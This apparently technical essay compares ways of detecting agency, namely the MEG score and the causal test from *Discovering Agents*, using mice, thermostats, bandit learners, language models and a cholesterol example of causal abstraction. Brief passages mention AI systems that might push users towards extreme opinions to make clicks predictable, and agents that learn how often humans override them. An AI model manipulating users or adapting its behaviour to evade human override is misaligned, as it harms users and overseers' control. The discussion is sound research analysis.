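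The mouse on the ice can't see the cheese, and at q = 0.9 it always goes right. The formula then reduces to log₂ r + log₂ n, where r is the probability that the best prediction gives to the mouse's action and n is the number of options. Going right every time is the only way to succeed 70% of the time, so the maximum entropy policy for that rate also always goes right. This makes r = 1, and with two options the score is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the modeller splits "left" into three equally good routes, always going right is still the only way to reach 70%, so r is still 1, but with four options the score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Both results agree with the paper's theorem that the score for a single decision is at most the logarithm of the number of options, and that a uniquely best policy reaches this maximum.

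Splitting "right" into three routes has the opposite effect. The most random way to succeed 70% of the time is now to choose evenly among the three routes, so r = 1/3 and the score is log₂(4/3), about 0.42 bits, whichever of them the mouse takes.

| Options on the modeller's list | Score of a mouse that always goes right |
|---|---|
| "moves" | 0 bits |
| left, and three routes to the right | 0.42 bits |
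| left and right | 1 bit |
| right, and three routes to the left | 2 bits |

Dividing each score by its maximum would make the last two rows 100%, but the second row would still be only 21%.

Merging the three routes to the left halves the score and splitting them doubles it, but neither changes any of the causal test's labels. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and they expect larger decision problems to allow more evidence. On that reading, 2 bits may be right for four routes, because a mouse choosing among them at random would go right only a quarter of the time. But this assumes that an aimless mouse would take each route equally often. If it would instead go left or right with equal probability, the modeller learns nothing more about the mouse by splitting "left".

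The score does soften one result. When the modeller merged left and right, the test labelled the position X a decision without qualification. If the modeller scores X the same way as D, treating the side where the mouse lands as its choice, the mouse "chooses" right 75% of the time and scores about 0.19 bits. This is less than a fifth of D's score, because the ice hides much of what the mouse was trying to do. A worse description should give a weaker result, and here it does. But when the modeller also merges the values of X, this score falls to zero as well.

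### Narrower goals and more ways to succeed

MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect as splitting "right" in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where a simulated agent tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it off course. They enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, and for each size scored a policy that was optimal for that goal. The score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. As more policies can reach a goal, reaching it becomes weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

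They then used a program to search for the utility function with the highest score. The highest score was between about 32 and 35 for every size of goal. With a large goal, the agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it had been optimal for. With four goal squares, the utility function the program found scored 35.4, while the one the agent had been optimal for scored 18.9.

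Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this kind of ambiguity as an objection to MEG and similar measures. They ask how anyone could distinguish an agent pursuing a goal from one pursuing a more detailed version of it, for example a tennis player who wants to win from one who wants to win by a certain margin. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The CliffWorld result supports their worry about goals, since the highest score went to a narrower goal than the one that defined the task. Their objection doesn't cover the mouse's 1 and 2 bits, where the list of options changes but the goal doesn't.

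MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge both problems as limitations of MEG, writing that it depends heavily on which variables the modeller chooses and may change if a decision or a target has two possible values instead of many. They treat the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals. This works well for the mouse that merely "moves", whose score of zero reflects how little the modeller recorded. But a modeller with two acceptable lists of options still doesn't know which score to report.

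### Scoring without moving the cheese

MEG has one advantage over the causal test when the experimenter can make only limited changes to the mouse's environment. It requires knowing what would happen if the mouse chose differently, but it doesn't require moving the cheese and waiting for the mouse to adapt. A mouse that always goes right scores 1 bit at both q = 0.9 and q = 0.6, so an experimenter who can't lower q below 0.6 still finds evidence of a goal.

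But the rock in the pipe also gets a high score. Suppose the rock could have any of eight sizes and only one blocks the pipe. In a model where the rock always has that size, it scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits for blocking the flow, more than the mouse scores for finding cheese. Kenton and colleagues designed the causal test to avoid this mistake. MacDermott and colleagues say MEG's main drawback is that it is limited to one set of circumstances. They suggest also calculating the score under interventions, but leave this to future work.

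Even then, the range of interventions would matter. By the paper's definition, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because they are equally predictable. A footnote describes a version that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. With that version, a mouse that always goes right would score 1 bit at q = 0.9, 1 bit at q = 0.6 and −1 bit at q = 0.4. A mouse that adapts would score 1 bit at all three. An experimenter who couldn't lower q below one half would get identical scores for the two mice.

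## A thermostat, a frozen policy and a bandit: which rule is said to adapt

In every case so far, modellers who disagreed about whether there was an agent had recorded different variables or values. Modellers can also record the same variables and values and still disagree, because they disagree about which rule has a chance to adapt in the experiment.

### A heater that cools

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns a heater on or off. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues do count it as an agent when they include the process that created it.

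An example with invented numbers makes the two verdicts easier to compare. The room starts the day at 16°C or 24°C, equally often, and the people in it want 20°C. An ordinary heater raises the temperature by 4 degrees when on, and the altered one lowers it by 4 degrees. The table gives the average distance from 20°C at the end of the day.

| Thermostat's rule | Ordinary heater | Altered heater |
|---|---|---|
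| On when the room is cold | 2 degrees | 6 degrees |
| On when the room is warm | 6 degrees | 2 degrees |

Two modellers use the same three variables: the starting temperature, the thermostat's signal and the final temperature. Both treat the thermostat's rule as the mechanism of the signal. The first modeller alters the heater after an electrician has installed the thermostat. The room ends up 6 degrees off on average, but the rule stays the same, so the modeller finds no arrow into the rule and no agent. The second tells the designers about the altered heater before they start work, and they build a thermostat that comes on when the room is warm. The heater's influence on the rule is a terminal edge, because the final temperature has no children among the variables and the designers would have no reason to respond if the heater ignored the signal. The test therefore labels the signal a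 decision and the final temperature a utility.

The modellers differ in when they make the change. If the heater in somebody's house is altered after the designers have finished, their failure to respond shows only that nobody told them. The thermostat alone had no earlier stage at which it could have received information about the change, so its failure to respond shows that it does not adapt, as with the rock in the pipe.

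In his commentary on the paper, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and that a thermostat together with the history of its design is a strange thing to call an agent. Kenton and colleagues admit that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Treating the thermostat as a fixed device is useful for predicting what will happen in a house with an altered heater, since it predicts the 6 degrees, but an explanation of why thermostats come on in cold rooms has to mention the designers.

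The rock is not an agent, because it was the right size for the pipe only by chance. If a mason had cut it to fit, the rock and the mason together would pass the test, even though the rock itself would be the same.

### Three policies whose training has ended

Kenton and colleagues treat trained AI systems in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to get more reward. Engineers usually fix the weights after training. Most such programs would follow a different policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the resulting policy.

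A critic on an AI safety forum tested this verdict on three policies, all with fixed weights. The first learned in a world of three squares where the cheese was always on the left, and it always goes left. The second learned in the same world but can see the squares, and it goes wherever it sees cheese, even on the right. The third is a language model that controls a character in a simulated world. When someone lowers the gravity, the model notices, reasons about the change and moves differently. The critic agreed that the first policy is not an agent, but thought it reasonable to call the second one an agent and obvious that the language model is one.

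The two mouse policies now run on the icy floor from the earlier example, where the mouse lands on the side it chose 75% of the time. The table shows their chances of getting the cheese, and the chances for a policy that someone retrains after each change.

| Policy | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right | Cheese on the left, mouse usually slips the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 75% | 25% | 25% |
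| Goes towards the cheese it sees | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Retrained after each change | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The seeing policy still reaches the cheese when someone moves it, but not when someone changes what the policy's actions do. In a model that includes the cheese's location, the policy's rule is "go towards the cheese" in all three columns. Moving the cheese changes what the policy sees, and so which way it goes, but not the rule. The test therefore finds no arrow into the rule and identifies no agent.

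The test still labels the policy's choice a chance variable if the modeller leaves the cheese's location off the list. The mechanism of the choice is then the overall share of trials in which the policy goes left, which changes from all to none when the cheese moves. But this response would remain even if the ice carried the mouse to a random side whatever it chose, because a policy with fixed weights would still head for the cheese. The response therefore fails the second half of the terminal-edge check. The list is also a poor one, since the missing location affects both the choice and the outcome.

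Under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, if the experimenter can move the cheese but not alter the ice, the seeing policy is an agent because it responds rationally in every available setting. It is not a non-trivial agent, because it responds to what it sees in the same way in every setting. The non-triviality condition is meant to exclude trivial cases, but here it also excludes a policy that does as well as any policy could.

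By contrast, MacDermott and colleagues' MEG score gives the maximum of 1 bit to a mouse that always goes towards visible cheese. Their model has no mechanism variables, and they point out that the causal test needs someone to label variables as mechanisms or object-level by hand. The two methods give different results for this mouse because MEG measures how well a goal predicts its behaviour, while the causal test checks whether its rule would change.

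Finding that a program with fixed weights is "not an agent" therefore does not show that it is safe. The seeing policy will find cheese in places where there was none during training, and if its goal were harmful, it would pursue that goal in new places too. Kenton and colleagues write that the notion of agency relevant to detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the system's creation process.

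The language model is harder to classify, because something in it changes when gravity changes. According to the critic, Kenton and colleagues treat the trained network as the policy and training as the only thing that could change it. If the modeller instead treated the model's reasoning during the simulation as what sets the policy, the model would adapt and count as an agent. The critic added that it is not always clear which division is right or how to discover it from data. An example small enough to calculate shows how the same learner can be classed as adapting or not adapting.

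### Two rounds with a bandit

A bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly pulls one of several levers and sees whether it pays out. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, uses a two-round bandit in an appendix to show where mechanism variables come from. Each round has a lever choice X and a payout U. The learner's rule in round two depends on which lever it pulled in round one and whether that lever paid.

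The appendix has no numbers, so suppose there are two levers, A and B, and one pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The learner is a simple program. It picks a lever at random in round one, keeps it if it pays and switches if it doesn't. When A is the better lever, half of all learners start with A, and 90% of them win and stay. The other half start with B, and 90% of them lose and switch to A. The chance that a learner's rule in round two is "pull A" is

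0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9.

When B is the better lever, the same calculation gives 0.1.

The test does not yet work on the two-round model, because the model has arrows from object-level variables (the lever and payout of round one) to a mechanism (the rule of round two). Algorithm 1 allows arrows only between object-level variables, between mechanisms, and from a mechanism to its own object-level variable. It stops with an error if the model has any other kind.

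Kenton and colleagues remove the forbidden arrows in two steps. They first marginalise round one's lever and payout, so that the payoff rule in round one directly influences the choice rule in round two. They then merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, leaving one choice rule and one payoff rule. Observing the merged choice rule means observing the rule in round two, and intervening on a merged mechanism means setting it in both rounds. The resulting model has one lever choice, one payout and an arrow from the payoff rule to the choice rule.

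The arrow is a terminal edge. The payout has no children, so the first half of the check has nothing to cut. In the second half, the experimenter makes the payout no longer depend on the lever, so that either lever pays 90% of the time, and then 10%. In both cases the learner ends up choosing A half the time, so the influence disappears. The test labels the lever choice a decision and the payout a utility, and identifies one agent.

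The random start matters because a learner that always started with A would stay with it 90% of the time when both levers paid well and 10% when both paid badly. Its rule would change even though neither lever was better, so the edge would not be terminal and the test would not identify an agent. The correctness theorem excludes such learners by assuming that an agent always breaks ties in the same way.

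Merging also settles when the experimenter acts, as the next table shows.

| Better lever in round one | Better lever in round two | Learners that pull A in round two | Chance of a payout in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90% | 82% |
| B | B | 10% | 82% |
| A | B | 90% | 18% |
| B | A | 10% | 18% |

An experimenter who changes the payoffs in both rounds compares the top two rows and sees the learner adapt. An experimenter who changes them only in round two compares the first and third rows and sees the learner pull the same levers as before while its winnings collapse. In this second case, the learner is in the same position as the thermostat on the wall. By merging the mechanisms, Kenton and colleagues give the learner a round in which to find out that the payoffs have changed.

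### The same learner with its memory on the list

The forbidden arrows can also be removed by adding a variable. This derivation, which is not in the paper, gives the opposite verdict.

Let M be the learner's memory, which is blank in round one and afterwards holds either "A looks better" or "B looks better". After each round, the learner records "A looks better" if it pulled A and got a payout or pulled B and got none, and "B looks better" otherwise. The choice rule is now "if the memory is blank, pick at random; otherwise, pull the lever that looks better". M is an object-level variable, like the lever and the payout. Round one's lever and payout affect M, and M affects the lever in round two, so no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism.

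The learner behaves as before and every figure in the last table still holds, but the choice rule is the same in all four rows. When the experimenter changes the payoffs, the memory's contents change and the learner pulls different levers by the same rule. The rule for writing to the memory doesn't change either. No mechanism responds to any other, so there are no terminal edges and the test identifies no agent.

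A modeller who keeps the memory but leaves out round one reaches the same verdict. The mechanism of the memory is then the share of learners whose memory favours A, which falls from 90% to 10% when the experimenter changes the payoffs. This drop looks like adaptation, but it also occurs when the lever choice ignores the memory, because the learner still keeps its record. The memory therefore fails the second half of the terminal-edge check and is a chance variable, like the archived copies of the thermometer blueprints.

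The correctness theorem doesn't settle which verdict is right. Most of its assumptions are about how agents behave, and a model without agents meets those trivially. For the list of variables without the memory, the theorem requires an optimal learner, and this learner isn't optimal because it ends up with the worse lever 10% of the time. With enough rounds, a learner could come arbitrarily close to optimal. The theorem would then support finding one agent for the list without the memory and none for the list with it.

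The test still identifies some learners as agents after the memory M is added to the list. Suppose the payoffs are always reversed in round two, and a more capable learner plays thousands of such pairs of rounds, starting each pair with M blank. In round two, staying with a winning lever now pays out 18% of the time, and leaving it pays out 82% of the time. A learner that discovers this will switch to the opposite choice rule. Because the rule responds to the round-two payoffs, the test identifies an agent. To change that result, the modeller would also have to list whatever the learner remembers from one pair to the next.

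The same can be done with anything that adapts. Whatever adapts changes something inside itself, and if the modeller lists that thing as an object-level variable, the rule that leads from it to behaviour stays fixed. In reinforcement learning, if the modeller lists the weights at each stage of training, the rule for updating them never changes, and the training process, which Kenton and colleagues count as an agent, no longer shows up as one. The thermostat's designers would also stop showing up as agents if a modeller could list everything that changes in a person's brain when they hear about an altered heater. Continuing to add variables in this way would eventually produce a model of the whole world.

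In practice, the variables a modeller can list depend on what an experimenter can measure and change. Kenton and colleagues require a clear way to measure and intervene on every variable. A program's memory meets this requirement, since anyone with access to the computer can read it or write in it that B paid when it didn't, but a mouse's memory of where the cheese was does not. The requirement therefore allows a description without agents for the program but not for the mouse, although the two may learn in the same way. The more completely an experimenter can inspect a system, the easier it is to describe it without finding an agent.

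### A language model's context

A language model's context is the text it can use when it produces the next piece of text, including the conversation so far. Its weights usually stay fixed while people use it. If the model plays the bandit in a conversation, the context contains the record of earlier pulls, which has the same role as M.

Suppose a language model plays exactly as the simple program does. A modeller who lists the context as an object-level variable will say that the weights fix a rule from context to lever, that this rule never changes, and that there is no agent. A modeller who lists only the lever and the payout will see the choice rule change with the payoffs and conclude that there is an agent. Neither needs to know anything about the model's training. The critic's third policy can be read in the same two ways, with gravity in place of payoffs.

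Jørgensen and colleagues use a formalism that suggests a frozen policy is not an agent. They represent a mechanism as a setting of parameters, which they say is more natural for AI agents whose strategies are parametric models such as neural networks. If the parameters are the weights, the mechanism of a model with fixed weights cannot respond to anything. In their essay on agency and causality, MacDermott and colleagues lean towards counting such a model as an agent. They use Dennett's ranking of agents by how they adapt: Darwinian agents by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. They place language models on the highest level, the Gregorian, because people can teach them some things in the prompt and they learn many things from humans during pre-training.

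Those two reasons refer to different rules. Learning in pre-training changes the weights, while learning from a prompt does not. To test learning in pre-training, an experimenter would have to change the world before training and then train the model again. Testing learning from a prompt only requires starting a new conversation.

### Two diagrams that hid the division

Where a rule is placed has also caused problems in published work on AI safety. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Everitt and colleagues for a content recommendation system. The worry was that a system rewarded for clicks might push people towards extreme opinions, because these make clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and concluded from a causal diagram that such a system would have no incentive to control how the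 user's opinions change.

Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. If engineers fit the predictions to data on past users, as is common, then a change in how people react to recommended content will change the predicted clicks, and so what the system recommends. The system then adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent. If the predictions come from a different procedure, which is probably what Everitt and colleagues had in mind, people's reactions need not affect them. The diagram is the same in both cases because it shows only the object-level variables. Kenton and colleagues conclude that readers can trust such an analysis only when no mechanism other than a decision's has an incoming arrow.

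Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose actions a human can override. They drew the agent's policy as a variable in the same diagram as its actions, with an arrow from the override to the policy. This could suggest that the agent sees the override when it acts. Kenton and colleagues treat the policy as a mechanism, influenced by the rule that governs overrides. An agent can then learn that humans often override a particular action without knowing whether they will do so this time. When the policy is drawn as an ordinary variable, a reader can't tell whether the agent has learned this tendency or sees the override itself.

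Leventov took such examples as a sign that the formalism gives no way to tell mechanism variables from object-level variables. In the recommender, he argued, the model of the user is a mechanism for the user's preferences, yet it is classed as an object-level variable because other object-level variables depend on it.

### Reflexes and ants

In the discussion below the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey objected that physical systems don't come divided into policies and other variables. He also thought one would need to know whether anything that leads up to a policy counts as a representation of the system's influence on the world. His reason was that an action cannot affect the earlier rule that produced it. If a diagram has an arrow from an action's effects to the policy, that arrow must physically start from a representation of those effects.

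Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy. He also asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen and, if so, how accurate the ant's belief about the battle must be for the representation to count. He thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

Tom Everitt answered that the reflex depends on the conditions in which humans evolved and therefore reflects "an agentic decision by evolution". It resembles a thermostat, which inherits its agency from the people who designed it. He gave the same answer for the ant.

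His answer works as a description of an experiment. If pulling a hand away from heat somehow always brought it closer, a hard-wired reflex would keep firing and the hand would burn. If the change lasted for enough generations, and people with a weaker reflex had more children, the reflex would weaken. It would weaken for a downstream reason, because this selection would not happen if the reflex had no effect on injury. A modeller who allows that much time labels the reflex a decision, and labels survival, or whatever else is at the end of the list, a utility.

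But Everitt identifies which larger process passes the test, while Carey had asked what counts as the policy in the body in front of him. MacDermott and colleagues give the examples of a species that grows warmer fur over evolutionary time and a person who feels cold and puts on a coat. Everitt's reasoning also makes the thickness of the fur as much a decision as putting on the coat. A biologist may accept that as a description of natural selection, but it does not separate animals that choose from animals that merely have useful features.

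The question about representations is easier to set aside, because Kenton and colleagues need only that the rule responds when someone changes the world. The mouse's rule responds because of what happened in earlier trials, whether or not the mouse represents the ice. Representation matters again when there are no earlier trials. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell a human about a change in what their actions will do, for instance in words, and a person must understand those words to adapt to them.

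Everitt seems to have wanted a narrower notion, "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. A human would be one, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and an ant probably would not quite be one. He called his thoughts on this half-developed. A language model that adapts within a conversation seems to qualify for any change that shows up in the conversation, since it needs no retraining. The bandit learner, whose memory holds one of three values, also qualifies.

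For each of these systems a modeller can name one rule that stays fixed and another that adapts.

| System | Rule that stays fixed | Rule that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | When the device on the wall turns the heater on | What the designers build, given the heater |
| Seeing policy | Which way to go, given where the cheese is | What training produces, given the ice |
| Bandit learner | Which lever to pull, given the memory | Which lever to pull, given the payoffs |
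| Language model | What to produce, given the context | How to act later in a conversation, given what happened earlier |
| Spinal reflex | When one person's hand pulls back | What evolution produces, given the dangers |

### Whether repetition settles the division

Everitt also told Carey that the paper should have made more of the bandit appendix. He thought it showed how to get "a natural partition of the variables" from only the object-level variables of a repeated game. The mouse example, with its separate trials, relies on the same idea.

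Repetition alone can't be what makes a variable object-level, because the bandit learner's memory is there in every round, like the lever and the payout, yet it isn't counted as object-level. A natural explanation is that the memory carries over from round to round, while the lever and the payout start afresh. One could then class whatever resets between rounds as object-level and whatever persists as part of the mechanisms. This rule gives the verdict Kenton and colleagues want for the bandit, and also for the mouse, which starts each trial in the middle square but remembers earlier ones.

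But other things persist between rounds too. If a round is an hour, a warm room is still fairly warm in the next round, so the temperature would have to be part of a mechanism, although it is the plainest example of something the thermostat acts on. If a round is a whole day, and the room always returns to its starting temperature overnight, the temperature is object-level again. For a language model, if a round is a single exchange, the context persists from one round to the next and belongs to the mechanism, so the model adapts. If a round is a whole conversation, the context starts afresh each time and is object-level, so the model doesn't adapt. Repetition separates mechanisms from object-level variables only after the modeller has chosen how long a round lasts.

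The modeller also has to choose how long to wait after changing a mechanism. The forum critic objected that the formal test leaves out learning, since it assumes that agents switch to the best policy immediately. Kenton and colleagues say that the experimenter measures a mechanism after learning has settled, but in an experiment somebody has to decide when that is. An experimenter who gives a mouse only one trial after moving the cheese will find it as unresponsive as a rock, while one who waits for thousands of generations will find that even the mice's fur adapts.

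MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the time scale explicit, with interventions on mechanisms at evolutionary or human time scales, and measuring how quickly a system adapts. This seems the best way to resolve the disagreement between Carey and Everitt. An experiment could show whether the reflex changes within a person's lifetime if its effects change, while the question of whether the reflex is a policy may have no right answer. The language model would adapt within a conversation and stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Two modellers who reported their verdicts this way would have no reason to disagree, provided they also agreed on which things count as the system's surroundings.

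### Changing a policy in the middle of a round

Even a carefully chosen round may not work for people. Leventov read the repeated-trial story as assuming that mechanisms change slowly enough that a modeller can treat them as constant within a single interaction. He called this assumption dangerously ignorant where agents can reflect and plan. Such agents, including humans, can completely change how they make a certain kind of decision because of a single event. Others who know this will allow for it in their own decisions, so the game in effect has arrows from object-level variables into mechanisms.

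A card player usually folds when an opponent bets heavily. Early in one hand she catches the opponent bluffing, and she calls every bet for the rest of the hand. If we describe her policy as changing from "fold" to "call", an object-level event has changed a mechanism within the round. Algorithm 1 then stops with an error, as it would have for the bandit if Kenton and colleagues had not marginalised round one. Leventov's objection is correct under this description.

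A game theorist would say that the player's policy was always "fold until I catch a bluff, then call", and that the bluff was information the policy took into account. This removes the error and turns her change of mind into a fixed rule with an object-level input, as listing M did for the bandit learner. The drawback is smaller here, because the player still counts as an agent if she would have played by another rule at a table with different stakes. But the modeller must write down in advance every event that could change her mind, and for a person who can reflect, that list may be endless.

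MacDermott and colleagues suggest in a footnote that another layer, with mechanisms for the mechanisms, could represent preferences about one's own preferences, which some people regard as a hallmark of agency. The bandit learner would have a lever choice, a rule for choosing levers and a rule for revising that rule, each able to respond on its own time scale. The card player's switch would be a change in the middle layer. Kenton and colleagues' definition gives each object-level variable exactly one mechanism and gives the mechanisms none, so the test in its current form cannot be run on such a model. A modeller would still have to decide which layer to put the memory in.

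## Total cholesterol: when a summary variable has no definite effect

If a modeller records only whether the mouse moves, making it move doesn't determine where it ends up, because it could move left or right. Many commonly used variables have the same defect. The standard example is total cholesterol, because experiments that tried to change it gave contradictory results.

### One total, two effects

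In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who notice that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease, and who recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know about the two kinds of cholesterol. LDL (low-density lipoprotein) causes heart disease, and HDL (high-density lipoprotein) prevents it. Diets change the two kinds in different proportions, so experiments with different diets have different outcomes. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous if setting a variable to a value does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

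In their toy version, each kind of cholesterol is either high or low. The table uses their risks, but the levels, 60 for low and 140 for high, are invented so that one low and one high level add up to 200.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 120 | 40% |
| 140 | 60 | 200 | 10% |
| 60 | 140 | 200 | 80% |
| 140 | 140 | 280 | 30% |

Setting someone's total to 200 can therefore result in a heart disease risk of either 10% or 80%, depending on how the total is reached. In the toy population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL. About 48% of people overall get heart disease, compared with about 61% of those whose total is 200. A doctor who took 61% as a patient's risk after setting their total to 200 would be wrong in both cases.

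Spirtes and Scheines consider how to answer someone who asks for the effect of setting total cholesterol to the middle value. One could give both risks, put probabilities on the two ways of reaching that total, or say "can't tell". They think it misleading to give a single risk without a warning, and they point out that a randomised trial would produce such a figure. The trial's results would not show that the risk depended on how the experimenters had changed the total.

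*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments that assigned patients to diets to raise or lower their total cholesterol. Some found that higher total cholesterol led to less heart disease, and others found that it led to more.

A total can also have a definite effect. Spirtes and Scheines change the risks of heart disease to 10% at the lowest total, 30% at the middle one, whether HDL or LDL is the kind that is high, and 80% at the highest. Setting the total to 200 then has one definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another illness, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. Setting the total to 200 still has no single effect on that illness, so whether total cholesterol is a usable variable depends on the effect being studied.

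### A doctor and two pills

The causal test for agents runs into this problem when the person whose decision rule adapts cares about heart disease. Suppose a doctor sees patients whose HDL and LDL are both high, so their total is 280 and their risk of heart disease, from the table above, is 30%. The doctor learns from earlier patients how many get heart disease with and without a pill, and prescribes it only if it lowers the risk.

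A causal model has two variables, whether the doctor prescribes a pill and the patient's total cholesterol. The mechanism of the total is the rule by which it depends on the prescription. At first the pill does nothing. The experimenter then replaces it with one that lowers the total to 200 and checks whether the doctor's rule for prescribing changes.

| Pill | Total with the pill | Risk with the pill | Doctor's rule |
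|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 280 | 30% | don't prescribe |
| Lowers LDL | 200 | 10% | prescribe |
| Lowers HDL | 200 | 80% | don't prescribe |

On the modeller's list, a new pill that lowers LDL and one that lowers HDL are the same experiment, because both change the total's mechanism from "280 either way" to "200 with the pill, 280 without". But the test's result depends on which one the pill lowers. If it lowers LDL, the doctor starts prescribing it. The total has no children on this list, and the doctor goes back to not prescribing if the pill has no effect, so the influence of the total's mechanism on the doctor's decision is a terminal edge. The test therefore finds one agent, with the prescription as its decision and the total as its utility. If the pill lowers HDL, the doctor still doesn't prescribe it, and the test finds no agent.

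More experiments don't settle the matter. Suppose a pill raises patients' total from 200 to 280. If it does so by raising HDL, the risk falls from 80% to 30% and the doctor prescribes it. If it does so by raising LDL, the risk rises from 10% to 30% and the doctor doesn't. An experimenter who only ever changes LDL will therefore conclude that the doctor wants patients to have a low total, while one who only ever changes HDL will conclude the opposite.

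The designer in the thermometer example also seemed to want opposite things in two countries, but there the public used different scales. Here the doctor, the patients' hearts and the modeller's variables are all the same, and only the experimenters' pills differ. Algorithm 1 requires the decision rule's behaviour under each setting of the other mechanisms, and for the setting "200 with the pill, 280 without" there are two answers, depending on which pill is used. If half the doctors in a country received one pill and half the other, the experimenter would see half of them start prescribing. The algorithm would then draw an arrow, and the ambiguity would not show in the results, just as it would not in a clinical trial.

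Listing HDL and LDL separately removes the problem. The prescription is then the decision, heart disease is the utility, and the two kinds of cholesterol are chance variables. Total cholesterol would also work as a variable if both kinds were equally bad for the heart, since a doctor who could cut the risk from 80% to 30% with either pill would prescribe either one. But a colleague treating the same patients for the illness that HDL causes would prescribe only the pill that lowers HDL. So a modeller needs some idea of what the agent cares about before accepting the total as a variable.

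The doctor can respond the same way to both mixes even if their effects on the heart differ somewhat. Suppose the risk at a total of 200 were 30% with one mix and 40% with the other, while the risk at 280 was 80%. The total would have no single effect on the heart, but the doctor would prescribe either pill. The mix would change the prescription only in cases such as a pill that swaps one kind for the other and leaves the total at 200.

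### Intervening and then summarising

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a general condition for a coarse causal model to be consistent with a finer one. Researchers now call the relation causal abstraction, and it has two ingredients. One is a map τ from fine states to coarse states, which turns "HDL 140, LDL 60, no heart disease" into "total 200, no heart disease". The other is a map ω from interventions on the fine model to interventions on the coarse one, which turns "set HDL to 140 and LDL to 60" into "set the total to 200". The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if, for every intervention i that the modeller allows,

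τ( P_fine( · | do(i) ) ) = P_coarse( · | do(ω(i)) ).

On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the fine model and then summarises the result. On the right, the experimenter summarises the intervention and then carries it out in the coarse model. Both sides must give the same distribution. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes this as taking two routes from the same intervention to the same place.

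The cholesterol example fails the condition. Setting HDL to 140 and LDL to 60 gives a risk of 10% on the left side, and setting HDL to 60 and LDL to 140 gives 80%. If ω sends both to "set the total to 200", the right side has only one value, which can't equal both. Rubenstein and colleagues prove, however, that in a simple linear model a modeller can replace many causes by their average and many effects by theirs, provided that each cause has the same summed influence on the effects. Total cholesterol would meet this requirement if a unit of HDL harmed the heart as much as a unit of LDL.

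They also place two conditions on ω. First, every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that someone could carry it out. Second, if one fine intervention does everything another does and sets further variables too, the same must hold for their coarse versions. Without the second condition, doing nothing to the fine system could count as an intervention on the coarse one.

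Whether a coarse model is consistent with a fine one depends heavily on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their own examples of exact transformations would fail with larger sets of interventions. Beckers and Halpern give an example from physics, in which the fine model of an object has its mass, speed and height, and the coarse model has its kinetic and potential energy. An object of 1 kg moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy and 9.81 joules of potential energy. If someone doubles its mass, both energies double. But a mass of 2 kg is compatible with any combination of energies, so in their scheme the change counts as no intervention on the coarse model, which therefore predicts that the energies stay the same. The energy model is consistent with the fine one if the modeller allows only interventions that set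 mass, speed and height together.

### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition of exact transformation is too permissive. In one example, a model in which X₂ copies X₁ and a model in which the two variables are unrelated are exact transformations of each other. This happens because the first model allows interventions only on X₁, while the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. The allowed interventions give the same results in both models, even though X₁ affects X₂ only in the first. In another example, no interventions are allowed and only one outcome ever occurs, so a model can be an exact transformation of a completely unrelated one.

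They therefore require the condition to hold for every distribution of the background noise, and they let τ determine ω. A fine intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if the states that each leaves possible match exactly under τ. Setting LDL to 140 and leaving HDL free allows totals of 200 and 280. No coarse intervention allows just those two totals, so this fine intervention has no coarse counterpart. Setting both LDL and HDL does have one, and both ways of reaching a total of 200 correspond to the same coarse intervention. A modeller therefore can't make total cholesterol meet the condition by mapping the problematic diet to a different coarse intervention. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also calls exact transformation arguably too flexible and adopts the stricter relation.

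Other work keeps the total and specifies which actions count as setting it. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to state how each coarse intervention is carried out. If doctors change the total only by prescribing diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, the error from using the total is smaller than if they can prescribe any diet. The doctor example would also have a definite answer if every pill lowered LDL and left HDL alone, but only for those pills.

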